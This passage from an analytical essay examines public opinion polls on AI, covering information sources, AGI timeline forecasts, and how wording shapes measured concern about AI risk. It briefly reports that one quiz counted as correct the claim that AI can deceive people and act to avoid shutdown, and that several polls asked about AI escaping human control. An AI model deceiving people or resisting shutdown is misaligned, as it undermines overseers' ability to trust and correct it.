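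People who took films seriously were not especially frightened, and were more optimistic than people who dismissed films. They may have been thinking of films like *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, rather than *Terminator*. More respondents considered *Her* realistic (54 percent) than *Terminator* (35 percent). People's existing beliefs about AI may also affect which films they find realistic. For example, someone who already thinks they could love a machine has good reason to call *Her* realistic.

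### Where people say they hear about AI

More recent surveys ask about sources directly. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults in the week ending October 5, 2025. The most common sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so it has an interest in the results.

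The survey also gave respondents 16 questions about what AI can already do. About a quarter got at least 12 right, and this group relied mostly on science communicators and traditional news. People with lower scores relied mostly on social media and traditional news. Eighty-six percent of the high scorers expected somebody to develop AI as good as skilled human experts, compared with 59 percent of the lowest scorers.

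Of the high scorers, 53 percent had a college education, compared with 22 percent of low scorers, and education could explain both what people watch and how they do on the quiz. The results therefore don't establish that science communicators teach people what AI can do, or that this makes them expect more of it. The quiz also counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down, so it partly tested whether respondents had followed news about AI safety. That makes it less surprising that high scorers were also more worried about the risks.

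The Future of Life Institute survey shows how self-reports of AI knowledge can mislead. Among people who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 36 percent thought that technical limits or governments would prevent AI far beyond human ability, compared with 15 percent of people who did well on the quiz. Whether knowledge appears to go with more or less doubt about superintelligence therefore depends on whether researchers ask people how much they know or test them.

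Americans name the news more often than social media as their main source of information on political topics, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ main sources of information on various topics are diverse* (2026). The survey, conducted in March 2026, asked about 11 topics, but not AI. The closest was federal regulation of technology and media companies, for which 44 percent named the news as their main source, 19 percent social media, and 4 percent friends, family or acquaintances. Another 17 percent said they get no information on the subject. The shares for social media and for no information were both higher than for any other topic.

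The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since regulation is a drier subject than AI and Pew Research Center asked people for a single main source. The categories also overlap. Someone who reads a newspaper article about AGI because a friend posted it on Facebook could answer "news", "social media" or "friends".

The news sources people prefer vary widely with age. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025), which asked about news in general, found that 37 percent of Americans preferred television and 27 percent social media. More than half of 18- to 24-year-olds preferred social media, while around 60 percent of people over 65 preferred television. Only 3 percent of adults preferred podcasts or influencers, although 15 percent had used podcasts or other audio platforms for news in the previous week. Forecasters often explain their AI timelines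 in hours-long podcast interviews, so most people probably encounter those forecasts secondhand, in a headline or a short clip, if at all.

### Using AI at work and at home

People can also form impressions of AI by using it. By summer 2025, half of US adults had used ChatGPT or a similar tool for work or study, up from 43 percent in late 2024, according to the University of South Carolina. Its researchers say that direct experience and existing attitudes shape opinions of AI more than age, gender or education do. Of those who used AI tools, 80 percent said the tools made them more productive.

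People's own experience with AI could shorten or lengthen the timelines they expect. A programmer who watches an AI agent finish a day's work during a lunch break may decide that AGI is close, while someone who asks a chatbot for a plumber and gets an invented phone number may think it is decades away. People's work also affects how much they could lose to AI. A University of South Carolina study found that people in creative and knowledge professions, whose jobs are more exposed to automation, were especially alert to the threat of losing them.

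Here too, it is unclear whether using AI makes people like it, because people who like AI are more likely to start using it. The share of Americans who thought AI's overall impact was negative rose from 22 to 28 percent as AI spread, which suggests that use alone does not make people much more favorable. Regular use also does not guarantee an accurate picture of what AI can do. In the Future of Life Institute survey, people who did well on the quiz used AI about as much as everyone else.

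Few Americans rely on chatbots for news. Gallup's *Use of AI to Get News in U.S. Is Rare* found that 7 percent of Americans relied on AI tools a great deal or a fair amount for news and information, and 57 percent did not rely on them at all. Even among adults under 50, only 10 percent relied on them a great deal or a fair amount. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports that the polling took place in May 2026 and that social media was the most common regular source and chatbots the least common.

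Many people trust chatbots, which could change where they get their beliefs about AI. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) describes a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, in which 58 percent of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Chatbots also ranked above faith leaders, corporations and civil servants. Some of these groups are unpopular, though, and a person who trusts a chatbot to explain a tax form may not trust it to predict when AGI will arrive. Respondents also distrusted the companies that build the chatbots.

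### Whom do people believe about AI?

Surveys disagree about whether people trust experts or their own friends more. The public relations firm Edelman (2025) polled 5,000 people in Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that 78 percent of Americans trusted "someone like me" to tell the truth about generative AI. Respondents trusted friends and family about as much, and trusted experts, chief executives and government leaders less. On average, they were about twice as likely to trust someone like themselves as a chief executive or government leader (Fortune, 2025).

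Other surveys show more trust in experts. In the Future of Life Institute survey, university researchers were the most trusted source of guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. When Edelman (2024) asked people in 26 countries and territories about new technologies in general, 74 percent trusted scientists, and the same share trusted "someone like me".

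Some of the disagreement comes from the questions. People may believe a colleague about whether a chatbot saves time, but want a scientist's opinion on whether superintelligence would be safe. Answers about "someone like me" may also largely measure how much people trust themselves, since a person who thinks AGI by 2027 is nonsense will probably imagine somebody who agrees. And the people respondents talk to may well have heard about AI in the news.

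In a 2024 survey, 51 percent of people trusted chief executives to tell the truth about new technologies and 47 percent trusted journalists, compared with 66 percent for company technical experts. In 2025, Edelman found that many people thought business leaders would not tell the full truth about AI. Yet journalists are one of the public's main sources on AI, and executives are among the people journalists quote most, so executives' forecasts can reach millions of people who don't believe them.

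About one in five Americans told the Future of Life Institute that they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The figure was 35 percent among people who had never used AI and 30 percent among those who were very concerned about its long-term effects. Better-sourced news stories may do little to inform people who trust no source.

People who trust researchers don't necessarily adopt their views on timing. Before answering questions about the future, respondents to the Future of Life Institute survey read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few respondents thought it would follow quickly. Because everyone read the same text, the survey can't show whether reading it changed anyone's mind.

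## How soon does the public expect advanced AI?

When the public expects advanced AI depends heavily on the milestone that pollsters name. Americans who see only the words "artificial general intelligence" tend to expect it within a few years, earlier than most experts do. When researchers specify a type of task and a success rate, the public's median forecast is years later than the experts'. In Sweden, most people say AI will never do every type of job as well as humans.

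### Early dates for human-level AI

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely "high-level machine intelligence" was within 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* gives their definition as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each one. They told respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. The median answers were a 54 percent chance by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068.

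Zhang and Dafoe also fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent in 2026. The same method had given 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

The AI researchers considered a stricter standard, machines that are better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this could explain a 35-year gap, partly because their 2017 pilot survey used another definition and also produced early dates. But the pilot asked about computers with the intelligence of an average person, which is an easier standard than the AI researchers', so it doesn't rule out that explanation.

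Some respondents may not have had a forecast. Someone with no idea might answer 50 percent for the first date and go up from there, because the probability can't be lower for a later date. That person might have given the same three numbers for 2040, 2060 and 2090. The 195 respondents with computer science or engineering degrees gave slightly lower probabilities than everyone else for 2028, with a median of 50 percent, and much lower ones for 2068, with a median of 73 percent.

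Another survey, by Toby Walsh, found a smaller gap. According to GovAI, the median expert in Walsh's survey gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, while the median reader of a news article about AI gave the same chance by 2039.

The earliest predicted dates come from a survey of 1,099 US adults reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). It ran between May and July 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. Respondents guessed how many years away the first AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence were. They could enter a number, say it had already happened, or say it never would. The median guess was two years for AGI and five years for each of the others. These medians exclude everyone who answered "never", which can make a median earlier but not later.

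The survey did not define the three terms. Sentience Institute, the research group that runs it, says it wanted to record what people already understood by them. It interprets the results to mean that the median American expects AI to become general first, and to reach human and then superhuman level soon afterwards. But experts often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean nearly the same thing, so the three-year gap may exist only because "artificial general intelligence" sounded to many people like the chatbots they had just started using. On Metaculus, a forecasting website whose AGI question does include a definition, the community forecast in December 2023 was August 2032.

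The lack of a "not sure" option probably affected the answers too. In a companion survey that spring, Anthis and colleagues asked 1,169 adults how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, and 10 percent said it never would. When they asked the same people whether AI could ever be sentient and allowed "not sure", 38 percent chose that answer and 24 percent said no. Many of the people who gave a number were evidently unsure whether it would happen at all.

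A year later, Dupont, Ali and colleagues asked Americans when an AI "as smart as a human" was likely to be developed (*What does the public think about AI?*, 2024). Fifty-five percent said by the end of the 2030s, almost the same as the 56 percent in their 2023 poll. That 55 percent includes 28 percent who thought it had already happened, so only 27 percent expected it between 2024 and the end of 2039. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "smart" meant, and more than 40 percent thought an AI would need to feel emotions to qualify.

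### Why most Swedes said "never"

Swedes gave very different answers in 2024. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 adults between June and October, out of a random sample of 4,046 they had invited. Respondents first said whether they thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans. Those who said yes then chose a time period.

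Seventy-two percent said it would not happen, 13 percent expected it within ten years, and 15 percent later than that. Among those who expected it, the middle answer was 11 to 15 years. The 25 percent response rate leaves room for error, since people interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

The share of "never" answers probably overstates how many Swedes had ruled out advanced AI. Respondents could choose only "will" or "will not", and the researchers counted "will not" as "never". Someone who saw a 40 percent chance would probably have chosen "will not". Zhang and Dafoe's respondents could express the same doubt as a probability.

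The phrase "all types of jobs" may also have made people more skeptical. Fors Connolly and colleagues point to a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, but the different wording put them 69 years apart. This weakens Zhang and Dafoe's argument that different definitions could not explain a 35-year gap between the public and experts.

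The Swedish answers are also somewhat inconsistent. More people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34 percent) than expected AI that could do every job (28 percent), although a superintelligence could presumably do most jobs. Respondents seem to have judged each description separately rather than from a single picture of how AI will develop. Far more (83 percent) expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, and 57 percent expected them within ten years.

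### A question that pollsters repeat

None of these surveys can show a long-term trend. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare, and that two series from the polling firm YouGov are among the few exceptions. One of them, *Robot intelligence*, has asked more than 1,000 US adults the same question twice a year since January 2021.

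Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) lists the five possible answers: most robots are already more intelligent than humans, robots will be able to become more intelligent in the future, they never will, "none of these", and "don't know".

This question measures whether people expect machines to overtake humans, but gives little information about when. "In the future" covers both 2030 and 2300, so the results would be the same if everyone who expected it in 2100 came to expect it in 2030 instead. The word "robots" may also make some people think of robot vacuums and others of ChatGPT.

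### Later dates for a precise milestone

The most recent comparison between the public and experts comes from a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2037 for the public, 2030 for AI experts, and 2028 for superforecasters. The public group, reweighted to match the US population, consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research, so it may be better informed than an ordinary poll sample.

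The three groups made similar forecasts for the near future. When the survey opened, the best AI model could do tasks that take people about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success on METR's benchmark. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, compared with 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters.

The public's two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Going from 3 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2037 would take about 1.4 doublings, or one about every seven years. Yet the same group expected a full doubling, from 1.5 hours to 3, in the roughly eight months left in 2026. Few people probably did this calculation. They may have added a modest amount to the current figure for the first question and picked a year that seemed far off for the second.

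The 2037 figure shows that the public expected slower progress than experts did, but the experts may have underestimated the pace too. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median for the end of the year and close to the medians of the experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI had also outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations on benchmarks in late 2025. The panelists gave their 2026 answers six months before METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic led Kokotajlo's group to bring its own forecasts forward.

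### Why "AGI" gets earlier dates than a coding test

When a question leaves its milestone vague, people can judge it by the AI they already know. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 33 percent of Americans said AI was better than people at questions that require complex reasoning, and 28 percent said it was worse. On factual questions, 44 percent thought AI was better and 18 percent thought it was worse. Someone who believes that AI already reasons better than people could sensibly say that AGI has arrived or is about to. Most people can't judge the eight-hour software task this way because they have never watched a programmer work on one, and they may assume that something so unfamiliar is a long way off.

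Asking about specific tasks may also remind people of what could go wrong. In an earlier survey, YouGov asked Americans whether AI would outperform human professionals at each of 30 tasks ten years from now. Translation ranked highest, with only 55 percent saying yes. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the median respondent gave a 54 percent chance that machines would do almost *all* economically relevant tasks better than the median person within ten years. An AI that can do almost everything must be able to do most particular tasks, so people should be much more confident about the easiest task on a list than about the whole list.

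That comparison is rough, because a professional translator is harder to beat than the median person, who translates badly or not at all. Also, the 55 percent is a share of respondents, while the 54 percent is a probability that one respondent gave. Still, the comparison suggests that people are more cautious when they have a particular job in mind.

Many people's surprise at the pace of AI is another reason to doubt that they hold their early dates firmly. In the 2024 poll by Dupont and colleagues, 51 percent of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and Quinnipiac University (2026) again found a slight majority saying so in March 2026. If half the country had really expected AGI by 2025, as the 2023 survey suggests, few people should have been surprised. More likely, many respondents came up with "two years" on the spot, as Zaller's account of survey answers would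 predict.

Forecasters seem to be more consistent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, such as a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI points out that a forecaster can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have a late date for AGI, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in the real world. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, who has argued publicly for longer timelines.

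A member of the public who takes "AGI" to mean a machine that can hold an intelligent conversation about anything could likewise have good reason to expect it before the coding milestone. The early AGI dates and the late coding date also come from different people, three years apart, so some of the contrast may be due to the samples.

### Asking for a chance or asking for a year

Even with a clear definition, pollsters have to choose a question format. They can name a year and ask how likely the milestone is by then, as Zhang and Dafoe did, or name a probability, such as 50 percent, and ask by what year the milestone will be that likely. Someone with a complete and consistent forecast would reveal the same beliefs either way.

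*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that used both formats. The milestone was AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that perceives or feels things from its own point of view. An AI could do every office job without subjective experience, so these dates are not AGI timelines. The survey sampled 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers, and each person answered in only one format. The table shows the median answers.

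| Question | US adults | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it already exists (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2075 | 2100 |

The two question formats appear to give very different timelines. Adults asked for a probability gave 60 percent by 2100, while those asked for a year gave 2075 as the year the probability reaches 90 percent. A straight line from 30 percent in 2034 to 60 percent in 2100 crosses 50 percent in 2078, 28 years later than the year people gave when asked directly, 2050.

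Part of the reason may be that people who had to supply a year could not answer "never". In a separate question, the median adult put the chance that AI would never have subjective experience at 25 percent. For someone who believes that, the probability that AI will have subjective experience by any given year cannot exceed 75 percent, yet they still had to enter a year by which it would reach 90 percent. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the dates earlier and less reliable.

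They then fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and compared the years in which the curves reached 50 percent. This time they found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.88, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large 88 percent of the time). The raw medians probably exaggerate how much the format matters, because the median answers for 2034 and 2100 can come from different people, and a line drawn between them may not describe anyone's forecast. The result doesn't prove that the formats are equivalent, though, and the effect could be larger for other milestones.

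Anthis and colleagues asked "how many years from now?", which avoids probabilities but doesn't tell people which year to give. One person may report the most likely year and another a year by which they feel fairly sure. The answers also depend on when the survey is run. Someone who steadily expects AGI in 2035 would say 12 years in 2023 and 9 years in 2026, which could look like a shortening timeline in a chart. If the median stayed at five years in every survey, the expected date would be moving a year later each year.

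### What the panel's 2050 means

The 2050 median for AGI that Lee compared with Benaich's "AGI 2027" comes from the same LEAP survey as the coding forecasts. It is later than many of the public's dates for AGI, but it can still make panelists seem to expect AGI sooner than they do, because they gave their dates on the assumption that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. They had estimated the probability of this in an earlier part of the question.

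The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it would happen before 2100, according to Forecasting Research Institute. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. These years leave out the 20 percent chance that the panel does not agree on AGI this century. To include it, multiply each probability by 0.8:

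| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

These figures therefore imply a 40 percent chance by 2050, not 50 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the chance on the "if it happens" scale reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 divided by 0.8), which is halfway between 50 and 75 percent. If the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, this happens in 2057 or 2058, so the overall median is seven or eight years later than the published 2050.

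This is only an illustration, because it combines medians that may come from different experts. In a panel of three, for example, the first expert might give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving this century, with a median year of 2040 if it does. The second might say 80 percent and 2070, and the third 95 percent and 2050. The group's medians are 80 percent and 2050, so the method above would put the overall date a few years after 2050. But the first expert's overall chance reaches 50 percent only at the end of the century, the second's some years after 2070, and the third's soon after 2050. The median of those three dates is after 2070, about two decades later than the date calculated from the group's medians.

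## How much do poll answers about AI risk depend on the wording?

The share of Americans who appear worried about AI, or who want to stop developing it, can differ by 30 percentage points or more depending on how pollsters ask. Wording has less effect on the overall direction of opinion. In good recent surveys, more Americans are negative about AI than positive, whatever the question.

### Four polls from September 2026

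In September 2026, as several leaders of AI companies were calling for slower development, four national polls asked Americans about the risks. In Politico's poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

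The table includes Politico's less alarming answers, which come from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by a Russian state news agency.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | September 13–15; 2,064 US adults, online | How big is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? (paraphrased) | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, small 15%, none 7% |
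| CBS News | Published September 18; US public | Several, including whether to slow or stop AI development | Slow it, but don't stop it; most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28; 2,140 US adults, randomly recruited panel | How fast is AI developing in the US? (paraphrased) | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30; US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |

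Politico asked people to judge the size of a risk, while Quinnipiac asked how they felt about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent might call that a small risk, which would leave them out of Politico's 63 percent. But because extinction would kill everyone, they might still tell Quinnipiac they were somewhat concerned.

The ten-point gap between the two polls could also come entirely from a difference in how many people didn't answer. About 15 percent of Politico's respondents gave no answer, compared with 2 percent of Quinnipiac's. Excluding them, the figure is 74 percent in both polls (63 out of 85, and 73 out of 98). The exact match is partly luck, since "moderate risk" and "somewhat concerned" don't mean the same thing.

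Each poll could also support very different headlines. A newspaper could truthfully report that 78 percent of Politico's respondents saw some risk that AI could destroy humanity, or that only 17 percent thought it almost certain.

Quinnipiac University's question doesn't specify how AI would threaten human survival, so it covers both a terrorist using AI to design a virus and an AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The poll therefore doesn't show that 73 percent of Americans fear an AI takeover.

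A blunter question seems to produce less concern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Even the liberal figure was 12 points below Quinnipiac's for all adults. Quinnipiac's "potentially threaten" is easier to agree with than "cause the end of", but the gap may also reflect YouGov's different way of recruiting respondents.

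AP-NORC's question about speed doesn't mention harm, and people can think AI is moving too fast without believing it could kill anyone. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the poll, brought up *Terminator* but said the main worry was losing jobs to self-driving trucks (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

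### Stop, pause or slow down?

Support for halting AI depends heavily on which other answers a poll offers. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development because AI was "good enough" and continuing it because of the benefits, 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people who chose Politico's pause might have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered one.

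People can also support both slower development and a pause when pollsters ask about each separately. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe, so at least a third must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, but a reader who saw only the pause figure would think the public was much keener on stopping than Quinnipiac's poll suggests.

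Some polls give people little reason to choose anything but caution. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Respondents who were happy with the current pace had to choose one of these options, even though 27 percent held that view in AP-NORC's poll. A 2025 Axios Harris poll found that 77 percent wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*. That wording ties slow development to getting it right, a goal few people would oppose.

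### What happens when researchers change the wording

In spring 2023, after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, YouGov asked Americans about the pause using three versions of a question. Depending on the version, 58 to 61 percent supported the pause and 19 to 23 percent opposed it. In April, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults a more neutral version. It explained why other technology leaders disagreed and told respondents that "some" had signed the letter, whereas YouGov told them in one version that more than 1,000 had. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 51 percent supported the pause, 25 percent opposed it, 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent were unsure.

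Rethink Priorities suggests that its neutral wording may explain the lower support. However, one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and 60 percent still supported the pause, compared with 51 percent in Rethink Priorities' poll. Much of the drop may come from people who chose the neutral answer. Among people who took a side, support was 67 percent in Rethink Priorities' poll and 74 percent in that YouGov version, a gap of 7 points rather than 9.

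Polls can also disagree when their wording is nearly identical. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55 percent said yes. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question three months later, and 70 percent said yes. That gap is larger than the one between the pause questions, so when a poll is taken and who takes part can matter at least as much as a moderate change in wording.

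Measuring the effect of wording alone requires a survey experiment, and Zhang and Dafoe included several in their 2018 survey. In one, they gave each respondent one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten technologies used it. GovAI reports that the term changed the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search, driverless cars and Netflix recommendations, but not for social robots. People polled about "AI" are therefore judging somewhat different things from people polled about "automation".

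But different terms don't always lead to different opinions. Zhang and Dafoe also asked respondents whether they agreed that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" needed careful management. The wording made no detectable difference (p = 0.15). More than 80 percent of Americans agreed with the version about AI and robots, though few people seem likely to oppose careful management.

A third experiment is more relevant to timelines. Zhang and Dafoe asked about AI's effect on jobs, and randomly varied whether the question gave no time frame or one of 10, 20 or 50 years. The time frame made no detectable difference to the answers (p = 0.22), and about a quarter of people said they didn't know under every version. Some people may expect the same effect on jobs in 10 years as in 50, but others probably paid little attention to the date and answered the general question of whether AI is bad for jobs.

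The time frame seemed to matter more when Rethink Priorities asked about extinction. Nine percent of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent thought so for 50 years. The same people apparently answered for both periods, which may have made the difference in dates more obvious to them than to Zhang and Dafoe's respondents, who each saw only one version. YouGov set no deadline, and 44 percent of its respondents called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely.

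### What holds under every wording

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, compared five 2026 surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. The surveys asked in different ways whether people felt positive or negative about AI, and in all five, more Americans were negative than positive. In Pew's survey, for example, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent were equally both.

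How much negative views of AI outnumber positive ones depends on whether pollsters offer a middle answer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac made people choose, and 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected more good. Gallup offered a middle answer in May, and only 9 percent took the positive view, while nearly 4 in 10 said AI did more harm than good, Semafor reported. The positive share was 25 points lower than in Quinnipiac's poll, and the negative share was about 16 points lower. As a result, negative views outnumbered positive ones by more than four to one, compared with 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's poll. The questions differed in other ways too, but people with mildly positive views seem especially likely to choose the middle answer.

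More Americans find AI exciting than Pew's 9 percent might suggest. When Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately in March, 80 percent were at least somewhat concerned and 35 percent at least somewhat excited, according to Texas Scorecard. These add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of respondents must have been both.

Roser considered only surveys that recruit people at random and excluded online panels that anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed.

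Older polls were less consistent. In early 2023, Monmouth found that 41 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, and 9 percent expected more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 31 percent expected more harm and 48 percent expected more good. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities thinks this may have made people think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities used an opt-in panel, so Roser's rule would have excluded its poll.

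### How many people worry without a reminder?

The polls above all mention AI before asking how people feel about it, which can make concern about AI seem more prominent in their lives than it is. In YouGov's 2023 poll, respondents rated several possible causes of human extinction one by one, and 17 percent said extinction from AI was very likely. Around the same time, Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause from a list, and only 4 percent chose AI, while 42 percent chose nuclear war.

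These results are compatible, since someone can say AI is "very likely" to kill everyone and still consider nuclear war a greater danger. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents also put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45 percent on average, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of 15 global risks. They put natural disasters at 69 percent.

In a YouGov poll, 46 percent of respondents said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. But "concerned" can mean that people think something is likely, that they think it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. Rethink Priorities therefore asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, and 72 percent said a little or not at all.

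The form of the question had a similar effect in 2026. Between March 31 and April 2, YouGov (2026) showed people a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to select all that applied. Forty-seven percent selected "concerned", compared with 80 percent in Quinnipiac's poll about a week earlier. Mildly concerned people may not have made the small effort to tick that box, or may have chosen "cautious" instead, which 54 percent of people selected.

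Rethink Priorities' respondents still saw AI on a list of options. Pew's 2025 survey came closer to an unprompted question by asking people to describe AI's risks in their own words. Pew asked this only of people who had rated the risks as high, and 17 percent of them mentioned losing control of AI. That is about one in ten of all adults, although others might have mentioned it if Pew had asked them too.

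AI would be even less likely to come up in answers to an open question about the country's main problems, because people could name prices, crime or health care instead. Such a question would measure how readily people think of AI, which affects whether they vote or write to a politician because of it. A question that mentions AI is a better guide to how they might react if a politician raised the subject.

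### When people have no opinion to report

Some respondents may have had no view on AI risk until a pollster asked for one. Political scientists call answers given without a prior view "non-attitudes", a term from Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and many people switched sides between interviews. Their 1956 answers matched their 1958 and 1960 answers about equally well, whereas if people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1960 answers should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and the rest were answering almost at random.

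Critics, notably the political scientist Christopher Achen, replied that vague questions can also make people with real opinions give unstable answers. Both explanations could apply to AI. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that its own questions might be drawing out "pseudo-opinions", because the subject was complicated and probably new to most respondents.

Pollsters can reduce this problem by offering "not sure". In the published results of AP-NORC's September poll, almost nobody is undecided about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar question from February that offered "not sure", and 16 percent chose it. Sixty-three percent said "too quickly", almost the same as in AP-NORC's poll, but the shares for "about right" and "too slow" were lower by a combined 14 points. This suggests that most of the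 people who chose "not sure" would otherwise have given one of those two answers. However, the polls were seven months apart, and if concern rose between February and September, offering "not sure" in September might have reduced the share for "too fast" as well.

Another problem is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever statement the pollster reads out. In a 1970s experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some Americans whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 percent did. They asked others whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame, and about 57 percent did. The two statements contradict each other, so some people must have been ready to agree with either.

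The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* used the agree/disagree format in June 2026, and 82 to 86 percent of likely voters agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under control. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, probably inflated these figures, but it can't explain all of the agreement. When Quinnipiac asked whether people supported or opposed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, 86 percent supported it.

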